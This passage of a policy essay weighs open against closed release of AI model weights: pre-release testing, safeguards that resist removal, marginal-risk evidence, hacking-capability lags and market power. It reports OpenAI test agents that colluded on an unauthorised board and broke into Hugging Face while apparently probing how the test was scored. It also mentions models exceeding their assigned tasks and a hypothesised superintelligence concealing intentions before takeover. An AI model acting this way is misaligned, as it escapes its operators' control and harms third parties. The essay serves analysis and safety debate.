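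Seger and colleagues agree with the Mozilla statement that a model need not be either fully open or fully closed. They think open release has done more good than harm so far, and they don't claim that any existing model was too risky to release. Their objection to the slogan that openness is an antidote applies only to models capable enough to cause extreme harm.

### Compulsory testing

Amodei's current position is close to theirs. In a post for Anthropic on July 27, 2026, answering the 2026 letter, he rejected a ban on open-weight models and called the ones without dangerous abilities a public good. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

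He wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would check whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological attacks and whether it reliably does what its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. In his view, whether open models are more dangerous should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

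This is a reasonable position, and consistent with his testimony in 2023, when he also put testing first. But a rule written the same way for open and closed models can still affect them very differently. Suppose a model is good at designing viruses. A closed developer could argue that it will monitor users and block dangerous requests. An open developer could not promise that, so the same test result might allow the closed release and prevent the open one. If the danger is real, the rule should do this. It would still limit the most capable open-weight models, and their developers are right to ask who sets the pass mark.

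Anthropic would gain from such a limit. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models benefit when open ones face more scrutiny, and reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up protecting the largest companies. Krikorian observes that the loudest safety arguments came as models were becoming cheap and competition was shifting elsewhere. The timing is weaker evidence than he suggests, since he also dates Amodei's warning to 2023. But Anthropic does have a conflict of interest, and Seger and colleagues raise the same concern about their own proposals. This conflict is a good reason to keep companies that sell closed models from designing or running the tests.

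Amodei admits that the tests would also have to be global, or developers elsewhere could ignore them. He thinks China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons because it would be in danger too. Until that happens, Krikorian's point about companies beyond Washington's reach applies to testing as much as to revocation.

### Safeguards that survive release

Openness and safety would conflict much less if developers could build safeguards that people with the weights couldn't remove. In 2023 Amodei called this "a much harder problem" than protecting a closed model, and said the Senate should challenge advocates of open release to solve it.

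One approach is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Seger and colleagues give an early example from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Users could easily disable the safety filter on the first version, and for later versions the company instead removed inappropriate images from the training data. This is harder to get around, because a user can't unlock knowledge the model doesn't have. Someone can still try to teach it the material through fine-tuning, but that takes suitable data, computing power and skill, so fewer people can do it than can disable a safety filter.

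Filtering training data probably suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave out specialised material on dangerous viruses and still have a model that is useful to nearly everyone, though not to vaccine scientists. It can't easily do the same for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same knowledge as finding one to fix, and few people would want a model that can't write code.

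By 2026 Anthropic was itself working on the problem. In his post, Amodei mentioned research with another company, AE Studio, on modular training, which broadly means training a model so that particular abilities sit in separate parts. In principle, a developer could then leave out a dangerous part and release the rest. He offered this as a reason not to decide in advance that open models must be riskier. But he wrote only that there "may be promising methods", and in the same post he described guardrails on open-weight models as very difficult to apply. The 2025 review from Mozilla's second workshop doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it largely set aside skilled attackers. For now, a developer releasing a very capable model should assume that a determined user can get past its safeguards.

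## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

### How much risk release adds

A determined user can get past an open model's safeguards, but the release has added little risk if that user could have got the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing this marginal risk. One of the cases they worked through was that of attackers who use a model to find flaws in software automatically:

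1. Name the threat. The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or governments.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw isn't enough.
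4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model. The developer of a closed model can watch its users, but may struggle to tell an attacker from a security engineer who asks for the same thing.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Models help them find flaws too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
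6. State the assumptions. Here, defenders must keep their lead in tools and actually use them, and better models must not tip the balance sharply towards attack.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about faked sexual images of real people. Photoshop had existed for decades, but open image generators let people with no skill make such images of a particular person, sometimes on a phone, and had already caused clear harm. That conclusion makes the framework more credible, because several co-authors were sympathetic to openness. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, signed the Mozilla statement, as did two other co-authors, Joelle Pineau and Stefano Maffulli.

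Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' account of cyberattacks. They concluded that, apart from a few cases like the one above, existing research was not enough to establish how much risk open models added. People sometimes mistakenly cite this as a finding that the risk was small.

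Some of the answers from February 2024 are now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack no significant advantage over an internet search. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is much weaker evidence of risk than a finding that the models do help novices, but it is far less reassuring than a finding of no significant advantage.

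Bengio and colleagues also found more evidence of real cyberattacks that used AI. Much of it came from AI companies' own security analyses, and nobody has similar records for a model on a criminal's own computer. Published cases will therefore tend to involve closed models even if criminals misuse open ones just as often, which makes the two hard to compare.

Tests of the models avoid this problem. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models it was compared with. The non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught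 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. So the model would help attackers, but these tests don't show how many of them needed it.

### How far behind open models are

The added risk also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched the best open-weight models' scores on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had equally good closed models in private before releasing them.

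The lag in hacking ability is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag has grown again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities reach everyone without the safeguards.

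On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The conditions favored the models, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Still, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar jump in the company's own tests. Success on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

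If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, anyone will be able to download a model with roughly these abilities by about mid-2027. That date is an inference from two separate measurements, not a forecast by AISI or Epoch AI, and it could easily be wrong. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its figure whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models had made since April.

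The best way to settle the argument about added risk would be to give similar groups of people an open model, a closed model with its safeguards on, or only ordinary tools, and compare how far each group gets on a dangerous task. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with every major release. They could do this for hacking by using a simulated network, which would harm nobody. For biology, they can't safely let anyone carry out the last steps, so experiments probably won't resolve all of the disagreement.

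### Whether outsiders find and fix faults

There is decent evidence that scrutiny makes technology safer, as Mozilla's signers claimed, but much less evidence that scrutiny requires access to a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues cite several cases in which outsiders found problems that developers had missed. The best known is a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini, who later signed the Mozilla statement, and Timnit Gebru. They showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the companies then improved it. But they tested the software without access to the weights.

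Open developers tend to disclose more. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 transparency index in which the developers of major open models generally scored higher than their closed counterparts. But when Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025, it published no assessment of the models against its own safety framework, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

Some safety research does need the weights, including part of the work of AISI's own Model Transparency team. Weights also let researchers repeat an experiment years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire old versions. These are real benefits, but they help researchers learn about models, and it takes further steps to use that knowledge to make the models people run safer.

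There is little quantitative evidence on those further steps. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list independent audits and more realistic attack testing among the advantages of open weights, but they argue for these advantages without measuring them. They also concede that downstream developers may never adopt a fix. Several of them work for Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate that problem.

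A public register of faults would help more than another list of advantages. For each fault, it would record whether the person who found it needed the weights, whether the developer fixed it, and how many users installed the fix. If finding most of the serious faults required the weights, and most users installed the fixes, Mozilla's claim would be well supported. If auditors with private access found the same faults, developers could get most of the benefit without releasing the weights.

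### Whether access helps defenders more than attackers

The signers of the 2026 letter argued that defenders need capable open models to keep up with attackers. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei objected to the assumption that broad access helps defenders more, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines, to show how hard such a defence is.

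Amodei has no measurements here either, and he presents the asymmetry as a worry. But he identifies something that matters in any field, which is how long a defence takes to reach the people who need it. A programmer with a good model may repair a software flaw in an afternoon, but vaccinating a country takes far longer however good the model is, so access to the same model helps a defender much less against a disease.

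Even in software, the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users can be long enough to matter. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Mozilla's browser, Firefox, into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases of the browser, the model produced attacks that needed one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each.

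This result complicates the comparison with open-source software. Somebody had found and repaired the flaws, as the argument for openness predicts, but the published repair then showed an attacker where to look. The result doesn't prove that open weights were necessary. A closed model might manage the same thing, though its developer could at least try to detect and block the attempt. Software makers can also respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. If they can cut the delay to hours, the balance may well move back towards defence.

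Closed models can fail badly too. The clearest example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

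OpenAI's sole control of the weights did not prevent the break-in, but it did leave the company free to work on the problem before releasing its next model. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model goes beyond its assigned task when the task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases with its usual safeguards off, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is encouraging, though a perfect score on a test modelled on one incident is weak evidence of how a model would behave in different ones.

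The incident shows that a closed model is not safe just because it is closed. It supports the Mozilla statement's weaker claim, that tight control is not enough by itself, but not the stronger one, because publishing the weights would not have stopped the agents. METR mainly needed records of what the agents had done, rather than the weights, to reconstruct what happened. A company can show those records to an investigator while keeping its model closed.

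Amodei wants testing before release to determine the balance between attack and defence. Tests can show how much a model helps an attacker, but the balance also depends on how quickly hospitals install updates or factories make vaccines, which testing a model can't measure.

### Whether openness spreads power

Krikorian wrote in July 2026 that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but bring in only about four percent of the money. The figures come from a Mozilla report, which describes the third as a share of "real-world AI usage". Both figures cover less of the world than his wording suggests, and they shouldn't be paired.

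Both figures come from OpenRouter, a service through which customers can send requests to many different models. It handled about 1% of global spending on running AI models, according to Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* The four percent comes from a study by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who recorded activity there from May to September 2025. In those months, open models processed about 20% of the tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Their share reached nearly a third only late in 2025, according to Shrivastava (2026) in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, so the four percent of revenue should be compared with the 20% of tokens.

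The sample could overstate or understate the use of open models. Nagle notes that OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch between models and are therefore more willing than most to try open ones. But the sample omits models that people run on their own machines, and being able to do that is one of the main reasons to want open weights.

Price explains most of the gap between usage and revenue. Open models cost an average of 23 cents per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed ones. At those prices, open models that process a fifth of the tokens would collect about 3% of the revenue, close to the share that Nagle and Yue observed. Krikorian calls the gap "the prize", but much of it is money that customers saved. Competition has worked well for those customers, even if the developers earn little.

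Use of open-weight models has since risen. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, measured by tokens, had open weights in August 2026. Seven of those eight came from Chinese developers. These figures are good evidence that open release can end the dominance of a few American companies, but weaker evidence that it spreads power widely.

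In 2023, Widder, West and Whittaker made the main argument against the idea that openness spreads power. They argued that even if anyone can download a model, large firms still own much of what people need to build and run one, so openness can leave those firms' power intact. Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this. They expect open models to help companies that build products on them, but, citing Widder, West and Whittaker, they say openness is unlikely to make the markets for computing power and specialised chips less concentrated.

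Hardware limits how useful a freely downloaded model is. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader on a general index, and the best one for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Tse and colleagues use the same limit to argue that the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced attackers. They may be right, but the limit would also make those models less useful to a small company in Nairobi. Advocates therefore can't fully claim both that few criminals could afford to run the best open models and that nearly everyone else will benefit from running them.

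Open weights do protect people from losing a model they already depend on. Shrivastava reports that the US order on Fable and Mythos 5, which LeCun criticised, left organisations that relied on those models without them for about 20 days.

But a company that releases one model has not promised to release the next. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the best closed models when it came out in 2024. The following year, Meta suggested that it might keep its most capable future models closed. By December 2026, the leading American open-weight model on Raschka's index was Amazon's, so Meta had not released the weights of any model that scored higher. A business that built on Llama can keep its old copy indefinitely, but it can't make Meta supply a better one.

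Better market data would settle some of this. It would have to cover many services, include models that people run themselves, and track the profits of chipmakers and cloud companies as well as model developers. If open models keep gaining users while most of the profit goes to the same few suppliers of computing power, Widder, West and Whittaker will have been largely right.

### Whether there would be time to correct a mistake

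Scott Alexander thinks that if open release turns out to be a mistake, society would probably notice in time. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, once one has begun. Campaigning for early action takes a lot of resources and usually fails, so he would save it for dangers where the first warning would come too late.

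He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He leaves out hacking because, although criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, though less comfortably. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he expects governments to panic and ban everything at that point.

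Alexander's own strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks happen randomly, on average once every two years, and that AI takes one year to get from the first level to the second. The chance of at least one warning attack in that year is only about 39%. Alexander replies that AI would also make attacks more frequent. If it tripled the rate, the chance would rise to about 78%, which still leaves more than one chance in five of no warning. He adds that hacking alone would probably alarm people enough.

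Hacking may well do so, but somebody also has to recognise the warning. If a poisoner used a model on a private computer, no company would have a record of it, and investigators might see only another small, incompetent attack. The larger problem is that a ban would come too late for the models already in circulation, so Alexander's argument works only if those models are still fairly weak.

He also expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn everyone and prepare. That matches Epoch AI's figure for hacking but is twice Raschka's for general ability. Six months might be enough to repair a lot of software, but defending against a new virus, as Amodei describes it, takes years.

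Özcan and colleagues are less willing to wait, and argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. The warning is fair, but it would justify restricting almost any new technology unless someone said what evidence would be reassuring.

The most useful evidence would be measurements, taken before release, of how far each open model's dangerous abilities exceed those of the one before. If these abilities grow in small steps, governments can probably safely wait for the first signs of trouble and then stop further releases. Recent experience with closed models is not very reassuring. In April 2026, AISI saw two of them make some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began.
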